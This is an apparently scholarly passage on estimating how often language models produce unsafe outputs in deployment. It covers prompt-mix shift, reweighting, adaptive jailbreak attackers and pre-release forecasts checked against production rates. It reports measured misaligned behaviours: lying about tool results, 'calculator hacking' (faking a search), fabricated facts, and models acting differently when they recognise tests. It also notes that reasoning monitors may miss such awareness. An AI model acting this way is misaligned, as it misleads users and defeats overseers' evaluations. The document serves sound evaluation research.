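Like repeated runs, importance sampling provides no direct information about prompts outside the test. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 prompts at random, measures each one's failure rate exactly, and finds that every rate is below one in a million. If 0.5% of the prompts in the pool always fail, there is still a 22% chance that she drew none of them. Without further assumptions, her 95% upper bound on the share of always-failing prompts is 0.99%, the same as if she had run each prompt once and seen no failures.

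Extreme-value forecasts get below that limit by assuming that the highest failure probabilities in the pool continue the pattern of those in the sample. This is plausible when the same process generates all the prompts and they differ by degrees, but much less so when a few prompts exploit a separate weakness, for example by being translated into a language that the safety training missed. The forecast could then be far too low, even if every probability used to make it were exact, because the other prompts' scores would not reflect that weakness.

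## What if deployment traffic differs from the test?

If the test's mix of prompts differs from deployment traffic, the Beta posterior is centred on the wrong failure rate, and running more prompts from the same mix only narrows the interval around that rate. This is a more basic problem than clustering, which makes the posterior too narrow but leaves it centred on the right rate.

### More prompts, same error

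Half the prompts in a test are attacks, on which the model fails 4% of the time. The other half are ordinary prompts, on which it fails 0.01% of the time. The failure rate for this mix is about 2%. In deployment traffic, however, only one prompt in a thousand is an attack, so the failure rate there is

0.001 × 4% + 0.999 × 0.01% = 0.014%.

The failure rate in the test is more than 140 times the rate in deployment, even though the model behaves the same way on each kind of prompt in both settings.

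With 400 prompts, a typical test has 8 failures and gives an interval from 1.03% to 3.89%. With 10,000 prompts and 200 failures, the interval runs from 1.74% to 2.29%, and with a million prompts it runs from about 1.98% to 2.03%. All three are good intervals for the failure rate on the test mix. The interval from a 400-prompt test contains the deployment failure rate only if the test has no failures, which happens less than once in 3,000 tests. Intervals from the larger tests practically never contain it.

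For any set of prompt groups, let t_g be group g's share of the test, w_g its share of deployment traffic and θ_g its failure rate. The test rate minus the deployment rate is

Σ (t_g − w_g) θ_g.

The number of prompts doesn't appear in this expression, so a larger test can't reduce the error.

Even an estimate that is too high can lead a developer to release the worse of two models. Suppose a new version halves the failure rate on attacks to 2% and doubles the rate on ordinary prompts to 0.02%. The test rate falls from 2.0% to 1.0%, while the deployment rate rises from 0.014% to 0.022%. A test with only ordinary prompts would instead underestimate the failure rate, because it would miss the attacks, which cause 29% of the old version's failures in deployment.

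Broadwater forecasts deployment failures by multiplying the test failure rate by the expected number of queries. At Gemma's 19.5% failure rate, a million queries would produce 195,000 failures. Broadwater repeats the calculation under several definitions of failure, but always with the same mix of prompts, so the forecast holds only if users send that mix too.

### Prompts chosen by their results

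Developers often build a test from prompts on which earlier models failed, because a test that every model passes can't measure progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of the company's flagship model, reports results on a set of conversations from production data, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models did not yet handle well. It also reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which came from models that OpenAI instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. The card gives 95% intervals for the jailbreak results and warns that performance on such prompts does not represent performance on production traffic.

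Selecting prompts this way has a predictable effect on the failure rate. Suppose an evaluator runs every prompt in a large pool once on the old model and keeps those that fail. Prompt i enters the new test with probability pᵢ, so prompts with high failure probabilities are overrepresented. If the old model runs the selected prompts again, its expected failure rate is

(average of pᵢ²)/p = p + Var(pᵢ)/p,

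where p and Var(pᵢ) are the mean and variance over the pool. With p = 2%, the selected prompts fail 2% of the time if all prompts are equally hard. They fail half the time if 4% of the pool fails half the time and the rest never do, and always if 2% of the pool always fails. If the failure probabilities follow Beta(0.1, 4.9), the rate on the selected prompts is 18.3%.

Suppose a new model also fails on 2% of the pool, but on prompts unrelated to the old model's failures. On the selected prompts it fails 2% of the time, against 18.3% for the old one, so it looks nine times safer even though both models fail equally often on the pool. For this reason, OpenAI describes the lower refusal rates of its earlier models on the jailbreak set as expected. Half of those prompts came from an attacking model that had not generated any training data for Astra, which makes the set a better test of whether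 the training generalises. The models that the attackers were originally trying to defeat are still at a disadvantage.

Human red-teamers choose new prompts based on which earlier ones worked. Suppose 4% of a red-teamer's ideas make the model fail half the time and the others never do. She tries 100 ideas once each, then tries 30 variants of each idea that caused a failure. On average, two ideas cause failures, and so do half of their 60 variants. She ends up with 32 failures in 160 prompts, a rate of 20%, with a Beta interval from about 15% to 27%. The average failure rate of her ideas is only 2%. Her first 100 attempts estimate that rate without bias, so she should record which prompts she tried before she knew what worked.

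Choosing prompts by predicted risk raises a similar problem. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) runs each prompt a few times, then uses information from the prompts themselves to choose which to run again. This finds more hidden failures for the same number of follow-up runs. The paper cautions that failure rates among the selected prompts are not estimates for the whole population, and that many of the hidden failures it found lay outside the tenth of prompts with the highest predicted risk. An evaluator could correct for this selection if every prompt had a known chance of being run again. For example, she might run all of the riskiest tenth and a random 5% of the others, then count each of the randomly chosen prompts 20 times. If she runs only the riskiest tenth, no weighting can recover the rate for the rest.

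### Stopping early

Unlike choosing prompts based on their results, stopping a test based on its results does not change the posterior for a given sequence of outputs. Suppose an evaluator draws prompts at random and stops at the first failure, on the 50th prompt. The probability of 49 safe outputs followed by a failure is θ(1 − θ)⁴⁹, the same as in a test with a planned length of 50. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(2, 50) in both cases.

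The stopping rule doesn't affect the posterior because it depends only on outcomes that are already in the likelihood. It changes how many prompts a tester runs but not which ones, so the model still fails on each new prompt with probability θ. But a red-teamer who writes 30 variants of a successful prompt has changed the population she is drawing from, and the Beta update wrongly treats those variants as random draws from her ideas.

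The rule for when to stop testing doesn't affect the posterior, but it may change the posterior's coverage at a particular failure rate. If the true rate is 2% and every evaluator stops at the first failure, the observed rates average 8%, because tests that stop early produce very high rates. The uniform-prior interval contains 2% in only about 80% of these tests, and nearly all the intervals that miss are above 2%. A reader who doesn't share the evaluator's prior therefore has good reason to ask how the evaluator decided when to stop.

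### Reweighting by group

If the evaluator knows which group each prompt belongs to, she can correct the mix. She estimates a failure rate θ_g for each group and combines the rates using the traffic shares:

deployment rate = Σ w_g θ_g.

Each θ_g gets its own Beta posterior. The shares also need a posterior if they come from a sample of traffic. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to several shares that add up to one. If the evaluator sorts a random sample of user prompts and finds c_g in each group, a Dirichlet prior with parameters α_g becomes a posterior with parameters α_g + c_g. To get an interval for the deployment rate, she draws a set of shares and a set of failure rates from their posteriors, calculates the weighted sum, and repeats this many times.

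Suppose she runs 5,000 prompts from each group in the example, and 200 attacks fail but no ordinary prompts do. If a group's true failure rate is 0.01%, 5,000 prompts from it have a 61% chance of producing no failures. The table uses uniform priors for the failure rates and treats the traffic shares as known.

| Group | Share of traffic | Failures in 5,000 prompts | Mean failure rate | Mean contribution to deployment rate | 95% interval for contribution |
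|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 0.1% | 200 | 4.02% | 0.0040% | 0.0035–0.0046% |
| Ordinary prompts | 99.9% | 0 | 0.020% | 0.0200% | 0.0005–0.0737% |
| All traffic | 100% | | | 0.0240% | 0.0045–0.0777% |

The interval now contains the true deployment rate of 0.014%, but its upper end is 17 times its lower end. Ordinary prompts account for more than 99.9% of the variance, although every failure in the test came from an attack. Testing another 50,000 attacks would barely change the interval. If she ran another 50,000 ordinary prompts instead and found 5 failures, it would shrink to between 0.008% and 0.025%.

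The prior matters again, because the ordinary group had no failures. A Jeffreys prior lowers the estimated deployment rate from 0.024% to 0.014% and the upper end of the interval from 0.078% to 0.054%. The close match with the true rate is a coincidence.

Uncertainty about the shares matters much less here. If the evaluator sorts 10,000 random user prompts and finds 10 attacks, a uniform prior gives a Dirichlet(11, 9991) posterior and an interval of 0.055% to 0.18% for the attack share. This threefold range barely changes the interval for the deployment rate, because attacks contribute little to its uncertainty. If the ordinary failure rate were known precisely, the attack share would be the main source of uncertainty.

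### The cost of unequal weights

An equivalent way to reweight is to give each prompt a weight w_i, equal to its group's share of traffic divided by its share of the test. In the example, an attack gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and an ordinary prompt gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the prompts are independent, the earlier formula for the effective sample size of a weighted test becomes

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

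For the 10,000 prompts above, this is about 5,010, because the attacks contribute almost nothing. In a test with 9,900 attacks and 100 ordinary prompts, it would be only 100.

The formula assumes that a prompt's weight is unrelated to its chance of failure. Attacks have much lower weights and much higher failure rates, so 5,010 is too low here. The reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample of 7,000 user prompts. She ran 10,000 prompts, so a random sample of traffic of that size would have estimated the deployment rate more precisely.

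She could do better still by choosing the group sizes in advance. For a fixed total number of prompts, the variance is smallest when each group's share is proportional to w_g √(θ_g(1 − θ_g)). With the true rates from the example, about 98% of the prompts should be ordinary. A developer who wants to know how easily the model can be attacked would choose mostly adversarial prompts, so one set of prompts rarely serves both purposes well.

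Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reweight outputs, but leave doing the same for prompts to future work. That would require a model of ordinary users' prompts, which could be used to estimate how often harmful outputs occur in actual use.

### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting depends on the traffic shares, which can be very small for the groups of most concern. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A random sample of 10,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing none from a group that makes up 0.01% of traffic. A Dirichlet prior that adds one imaginary message to each of 200 groups would assign about 0.01% to any group absent from such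 a sample, so the estimate for a group this rare could come entirely from the prior.

Sorting millions of messages with an automated detector reduces sampling error but introduces false alarms. If 0.01% of messages belong to a group, and the detector finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the measured share will be 0.11%, eleven times the true share. OpenAI compares this problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

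Weighting failure rates by traffic share corrects the mix of groups, but not differences between tested and real prompts within a group. In OpenAI's automated evaluation, an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by the 0.05% traffic share gives an estimate of about 45 failures per million messages. But OpenAI selected the examples because they were likely to elicit undesired responses, so the 9% does not apply to an average message in that group.

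Smaller groups make this assumption more plausible. For example, an evaluator could separate direct requests for self-harm instructions from ambiguous expressions of distress and estimate a failure rate for each. But each added group needs its own prompts and an estimate of its share of traffic, and separate uniform priors can inflate a very low overall rate, as they did for individual prompts. The group rates must also stay the same after release, but they can change if a developer updates the model or adds a filter, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. For some tests, OpenAI uses prompts representative of ChatGPT use, which reduces the need for weights.

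### Bounds for untested prompts

Reweighting can't correct for a group with no prompts in the test, but the evaluator can still bound its effect. Let q be the untested share of traffic and θ the failure rate on the rest. The untested prompts might never fail or always fail, so the deployment rate lies between

(1 − q)θ and (1 − q)θ + q.

If θ is 0.014% and q is 1%, the upper limit is 1.01%. To keep the limit below 0.1%, q has to be less than 0.09%, no matter how many prompts she has run from the tested groups.

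A sample of traffic can help bound q. If the evaluator sorts 3,000 random user prompts and all of them belong to tested groups, a uniform prior gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.12% on the untested share. The reweighted posterior above gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.078% on the tested share's failure rate. Together, these bounds put the deployment failure rate below about 0.20% with at least 95% probability. More than half of that 0.20% comes from the untested groups. She could lower it by justifying a maximum failure rate for their prompts. If they fail at most 10% of the time, their contribution falls from 0.12% to 0.012%.

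If the evaluator can't divide the prompts into groups, she can compare the two distributions as a whole. The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and the traffic assign to any set of prompts. (It is half the variation distance used earlier for finite pools.) Each prompt's failure probability is between 0 and 1, so

|deployment rate − test rate| ≤ total-variation distance.

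In the example, the distance is 49.9 percentage points, because attacks make up 50% of the test and 0.1% of traffic. The bound allows a deployment rate from 0% to 51.9%. Even if the distance were one percentage point, a model that fails on 0.014% of test prompts could fail on up to 1.014% of user prompts. To be informative about failures this rare, the bound would need a distance below a hundredth of a percentage point, and no practical sample could show that two distributions of text are that close.

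If no prompt fails with probability above m, the distance can be multiplied by m, which tightens the bound. With m = 4%, the maximum difference is 1.996 percentage points, close to the actual 1.991. But a single jailbreak that always works would raise m to 100%, and the bound would be no tighter than before.

A limit on the ratio between the two distributions is more useful for low failure rates. If no kind of prompt is more than R times as common in traffic as in the test, the deployment rate is at most R times the test rate. With R = 3, a test rate of 0.01% means a deployment rate of at most 0.03%. The evaluator has to justify R, and if any kind of user prompt is missing from the test, R is infinite.

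### Operational profiles

Software reliability engineers call the expected mix of uses an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses operational profiles to evaluate language models, with a method called HIP-LLM. The paper defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, for a particular profile. Under the reweighted posterior in the table above, the probability that the next 1,000 user prompts all produce safe outputs is about 80%.

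HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Within a domain, the subdomains' success rates come from a shared Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration ν, as in Bowyer and colleagues' model for clustered prompts. Results in one domain don't affect the estimates for another. The method averages the subdomains' success rates, weighted by their shares of use within the domain, and then averages across domains in the same way.

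The method also replaces a single prior with a range of priors. μ has a Beta(a, b) prior and ν has a Gamma(c, d) prior, and the assessor gives an interval for each of the four parameters. The software samples combinations from these intervals, calculates a posterior for each, and reports the lowest and highest probabilities it finds for every success rate. A simple version works for the ordinary prompts above. After no failures in 5,000 prompts, priors from Beta(0.1, 1) to Beta(1, 1) give posterior mean failure rates from 0.002% to 0.02%. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of prior, and a single credible interval would not show it.

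Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on two sets of coding tasks and two of reading questions, counting each correct answer as a success. The effect of the task mix varied greatly between models. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly on one reading set but only 55% on the other. When the second set's share of reading tasks rose from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's expected accuracy on reading fell from about 87% to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the two sets, so the same change lowered its expected accuracy only from about 89% to 85%. The mix is largely unimportant if a model does about equally well on everything, but safety evaluators can't expect that when some prompts are written to cause failures.

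The evidence for the method as a whole is weaker. The paper's weights and accuracies imply an overall accuracy of about 68% for GPT-4o, yet the paper reports an expected reliability of roughly 80–87% on the next task for all four models. The researchers also ran a simulation with a known true reliability of 58.6%, comparing the true profile with one based on data-set sizes and one with random errors of up to 20%. In the larger of two simulated tests, the true profile gave no smaller error than the profile based on data-set sizes. In two cases from that test, HIP-LLM's range of posterior medians lies entirely below its 90% interval, which is impossible under the paper's definitions. The researchers do not report how often the intervals contain the true reliability over repeated tests, so the simulation provides no evidence on calibration.

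The profiles were not real either, because their weights came from benchmark sizes. The researchers say this is unsuitable for actual deployments and suggest that developers collect usage logs, sort tasks into groups, count the tasks in each group, and update the shares as new logs arrive. They restrict the method to tasks that start in a fresh session, because memory of earlier tasks can make outcomes dependent. Safety tests would also need a different range of priors, since even the most optimistic prior for μ in the main experiments has a mean failure rate of one in 13.

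### How user prompts shift

A profile describes traffic from the period its logs cover. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how quickly such a profile becomes outdated. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of about a million queries that people submitted to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. They kept the first message of each English conversation and compared these prompts across periods, user groups and places.

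The researchers measured similarity mainly with MAUVE, which compares how two sets of texts are distributed across regions of an embedding space. A score of 1 means the distributions match, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and the score tended to fall as the gap between periods grew. Groups of users who differed in how early they joined or how often they wrote averaged 0.61, and prompts from different cities or states averaged 0.05. In a small sample that the researchers read, later prompts were longer and gave more detailed instructions, while heavy users often repeated templates.

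This is good evidence that a test matched to one period or one group of users may not match another. But MAUVE is not a total-variation distance, so an evaluator can't use these scores in the bound above. They also don't show whether the groups with high failure rates became more or less common.

Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one setting and compared each with a model trained on prompts from the setting used for evaluation. GPT-4o judged which of the two responses was better. The first model lost 73% of comparisons on average, which the paper reports as "performance loss". It lost 87–88% when the settings differed by user group or place, but 44% when they differed by time, where it won 37%. In the comparisons over time, both models were trained on the same earlier months, which probably made them more alike. None of these figures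 measures how a single model's rate of unsafe outputs changes when its users change.

When the traffic mix changes but the failure rate within each group doesn't, an evaluator can update her estimate without running the model again. If attacks rise from 0.1% to 1% of traffic in the running example, the deployment failure rate rises from 0.014% to 0.050%. If users start writing prompts unlike any in the existing groups, she needs new tests. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* also calls for renewed evaluation when traffic or the system's configuration changes.

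### Attackers who adapt

Attackers adapt their prompts to the model's weaknesses, while ordinary users change theirs for mostly unrelated reasons. Attack prompts after release therefore depend on the model, its safeguards and what other attackers have published, so there is no fixed distribution of attacks for an evaluator to sample in advance. Even perfect logs from the previous model would contain attacks adapted to that model rather than to the new one.

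Suppose the 5,000 attacks in the example came from 100 templates with 50 prompts each, and that four templates always work and the others never do. This gives the observed failure rate of 4%. Once attackers discover and share the four working templates, they have no reason to use the other 96. The failure rate on attacks then rises to 100%, and the overall failure rate in deployment rises from 0.014% to 0.11%, even if the model and the share of traffic that is attacks stay the same. That share would probably grow too, because a jailbreak that always works attracts people who would not have bothered with one that works 4% of the time.

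An evaluator can still measure the failure rate against a specified attacker. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that probe the model, read its answers and adjust their strategy over several turns. It counts the defence as successful at a budget of n attempts only if the model avoids unsafe assistance in all n. If requests are drawn at random and all n attempts at a request count as one trial, the Beta posterior can be calibrated for that attacker and budget. The failure rate would be different for a more skilled attacker, or one who has learned from earlier users.

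She could put an upper limit on the deployment failure rate by assuming that every attack succeeds. If the failure rate on ordinary traffic is 0.01%, the deployment rate is at most 0.11% when attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, and 1.01% when they make up 1%. This limit holds however attackers adapt their prompts, but it depends on attacks' share of traffic.

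## Have pre-release estimates matched deployment rates?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of deployment failure rates with the rates measured after release for three OpenAI models. Most of the forecasts had the right order of magnitude. But for the newest model, Beta intervals calculated from the paper's published figures do not contain the measured rate in almost half of the categories.

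### Replaying earlier conversations

The method takes its prompts from recent traffic, so it needs no group weights. The researchers drew a random sample of user messages from conversations with the previous model and kept each conversation up to that message. The new model wrote the next response. GPT-5 Thinking, with separate instructions for each category, labelled the responses. The forecast was the share it labelled as failures. After release, it labelled responses from real conversations with the new model in the same way.

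Of the 20 categories, eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine covered misaligned behaviour and evaluation awareness, such as lying about the output of a tool or stating that a conversation is a test. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering.

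The target population included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI employees, traffic from other companies' software, the coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. OpenAI also tested its own models with its own judge, and a consistent error by that judge would affect both the forecast and the realized rate.

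The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the realized rates. The main results use these April forecasts.

### How close the forecasts came

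Forecast and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across the 60 combinations of category and model. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the realized rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

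A high correlation between forecast and outcome is easy to get because some categories are a hundred times more common than others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a log-scale correlation of about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's production rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both, and the worst error from using the old rates is a factor of five.

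The researchers' first registered test compared the simulation's forecasts with the old rates using negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a forecast gives the observed number of failures a higher probability. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its large errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed a large success on lying about tools, where the rate rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 and the forecast was 198. The simulation did better where behaviour had changed substantially. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, its forecast was closer to the observed rate than the old rate was.

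The second test compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", production prompts on which earlier models had failed. To turn results on these prompts into a production rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results from three earlier models. This is a weak baseline, because a line has two free parameters and each was fitted to only three points. The simulation scored better in six of the nine categories that had such prompts (p = 0.047).

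That p-value is not confirmatory, because the researchers corrected two mistakes after they had seen the outcomes. One was in the estimates from the challenging prompts, and fixing it made those estimates better. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage:

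| Forecasts | Against old rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April, blind to outcomes | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| April, after corrections | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may only need to know whether a failure will become more or less common. When the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

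Extremism accounts for much of this difference. No model produced an unsafe output on the challenging prompts for extremism, so these prompts predicted no change for any of the three releases, and the researchers counted all three predictions as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 on large changes and 17 of 24 on all changes, while the challenging prompts score 7 of 10 and 16 of 24. The simulation therefore did better mainly because it had enough prompts to detect a failure that occurs about once per 100,000 responses.

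The simulation predicts whether a rate will rise or fall by comparing the old and new models' simulated rates. For harassment, GPT-5.2 had a simulated rate of 37.6 per 100,000 but a production rate of 56.0. An error that lowers both models' simulated rates by a similar factor largely cancels when the evaluator compares them, but not when she compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's production rate.

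OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at release, lists GPT-5.2's rates beside simulated GPT-5.4 rates for the 11 kinds of disallowed content. It forecast that harassment would fall from 55.9 to 46.6 per 100,000, for example, but the later study found that it rose from 56.0 to 63.4. Compared with the study's production rates, the forecasts had the right direction of change in only 4 of the 11 categories and were too low in 10. The card had predicted that production rates would be lower than the simulated ones, because filters and other safeguards would stop some unsafe outputs. Part of the gap may come from changes in measurement, since the two documents also disagree about some of GPT-5.2's rates (59.5 against 88.7 for sexual content).

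### Testing the Beta intervals

The study reports point forecasts without credible intervals, but its figures are enough to calculate them. Each forecast is the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior, (k + ½)/(n + 1) for k failures in n responses. Williams and colleagues don't state n, but they drew on about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. If n is 200,000, the harassment forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 corresponds to a Beta(73, 199,928) posterior. Its 95% interval, 28.6 to 45.3 per 100,000, is below the realized rate of 63.4.

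The realized rate also has sampling error, because it comes from a sample of about 700,000 responses. If both samples are random draws from the same population with failure rate θ, the difference between the two observed rates has variance

θ(1 − θ) × (1/200,000 + 1/700,000).

This is 1.29 times the variance from the simulation alone, so the interval should be about 13% wider. The harassment interval becomes 27.6 to 46.5, still well below 63.4. The table gives the widened intervals for ten categories, with all rates per 100,000 responses.

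| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | 95% interval for realized rate | Realized rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 27.6–46.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 17.8–33.5 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 4.0–12.8 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 10.2–22.7 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4–9.7 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 6.0–16.2 | 32.1 |
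| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 110–145 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 311–368 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 177–221 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 0.3–4.3 | 35.2 |

The interval contains the realized rate in 11 of the 20 categories, whereas a calibrated method would average 19. The exact sample size makes little difference, since the count would be 12 with 100,000 simulated responses and about 10 with 300,000. The realized rate was above the interval in eight of the nine misses and below it in the other, concealed uncertainty.

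Related prompts probably don't explain the largest misses. If clustering multiplied both sampling variances by the same design effect, that effect would have to be about 7 to bring the harassment forecast within the margin of error, and about 50 for calculator hacking. Effects that large are implausible in a random sample of user messages. Sampling more responses would not have corrected these misses.

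An interval based on past forecast errors would have reflected the uncertainty better. Dividing and multiplying each forecast by 3.6 gives ranges that contain 19 of the 20 realized rates. For harassment, the range is about 10 to 131 per 100,000. The factor comes from those same 20 results, so an evaluator would have to test it on the next release. With GPT-5.2's production rates as the forecast instead, the factor would be 4.7.

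Some forecast errors are consistent enough to correct. The harassment forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 per 100,000, and the realized rates were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4. Each realized rate was between 1.7 and 2.0 times the forecast. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by 1.87, the average ratio for the two earlier models, would have given 68, and the interval scaled by the same factor would have contained the realized rate. This correction doesn't work for hate, because the realized rate was above the forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 but below it for GPT-5.2.

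### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. In this replay, the model and the mix of prompts are the same as in production, so apart from sampling error, any difference from the production rate must come from the simulated environment. Comparing this replay with the original forecast isolates the effect of using prompts from GPT-5.2's users. The overall error is the product of the two:

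realized rate / forecast = (realized rate / replay of own traffic) × (replay of own traffic / forecast).

The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they sampled responses with different software from the production system, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate. For example, the result of a web search depends on what is online at the time.

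This is encouraging for the method, because a developer has more control over its own software than over its users. But the models were all closely related and released within months of one another. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about a model with substantially new abilities, which people might use in new ways.

The rates also changed during deployment. They typically differed more between weeks of the same deployment than between successive models, though the largest changes occurred between models. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during deployment, which could explain some of this variation. The realized rates for GPT-5.4 cover only days 7 to 21 after release, so even a perfect forecast for that period could be wrong a month later. The researchers drew their prompts from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have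 been a better choice.

### Failures nobody was counting

A forecast for 20 categories doesn't cover failures outside them, so the researchers also ran an automated search for new kinds of misaligned behaviour. Their third registered prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind at a rate above 2.86 per 100,000. They assumed that the search would find any kind that occurred at least ten times in the 700,000 production responses. A kind occurring at the threshold rate would be expected to appear 20 times, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

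The search found none, which supports the prediction. The bound depends on the assumption that the search never misses a behaviour with ten examples, and there is little evidence for that. Over the whole period, the researchers knew of only one significant new misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Their search would have found it in the simulated responses, but they established this afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common.

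### When the model recognises a test

A test can have the right prompts and still give the wrong failure rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts that it takes for real use and 0.5% of prompts that it takes for a test. If it recognises every test prompt, an evaluator with 400 prompts will see two failures on average, and her 95% interval will contain the deployment rate of 2% in only about a third of tests. With more prompts, the interval would contain that rate even less often. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

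Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from real use or a test. They also used one program to find statements in the model's written reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, and another to find "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others oversee or grade the model.

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
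|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The conventional tests included exam questions, coding tasks and alignment tests, and their format often revealed their purpose. Evaluation awareness was no higher in simulated conversations than in production, presumably because a person had written the prompts for a real purpose. Awareness therefore probably doesn't explain why so many forecasts were too low. However, the researchers made this comparison with GPT-5.2 replaying its own traffic, not with the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

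These measurements may not apply to newer models. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra can detect when someone is evaluating and monitoring it. It also quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra can answer a question while its written reasoning is about something else. A search of that reasoning could therefore miss evaluation awareness that affects the model's behaviour.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

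Outside evaluators seldom have access to a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

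The judge that labelled misaligned behaviour could read the model's private reasoning, which outside evaluators usually can't see. Without the reasoning, the average error in the misaligned-behaviour categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. Errors were much larger in six categories related to tools and multi-step tasks, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. WildChat contains few such tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

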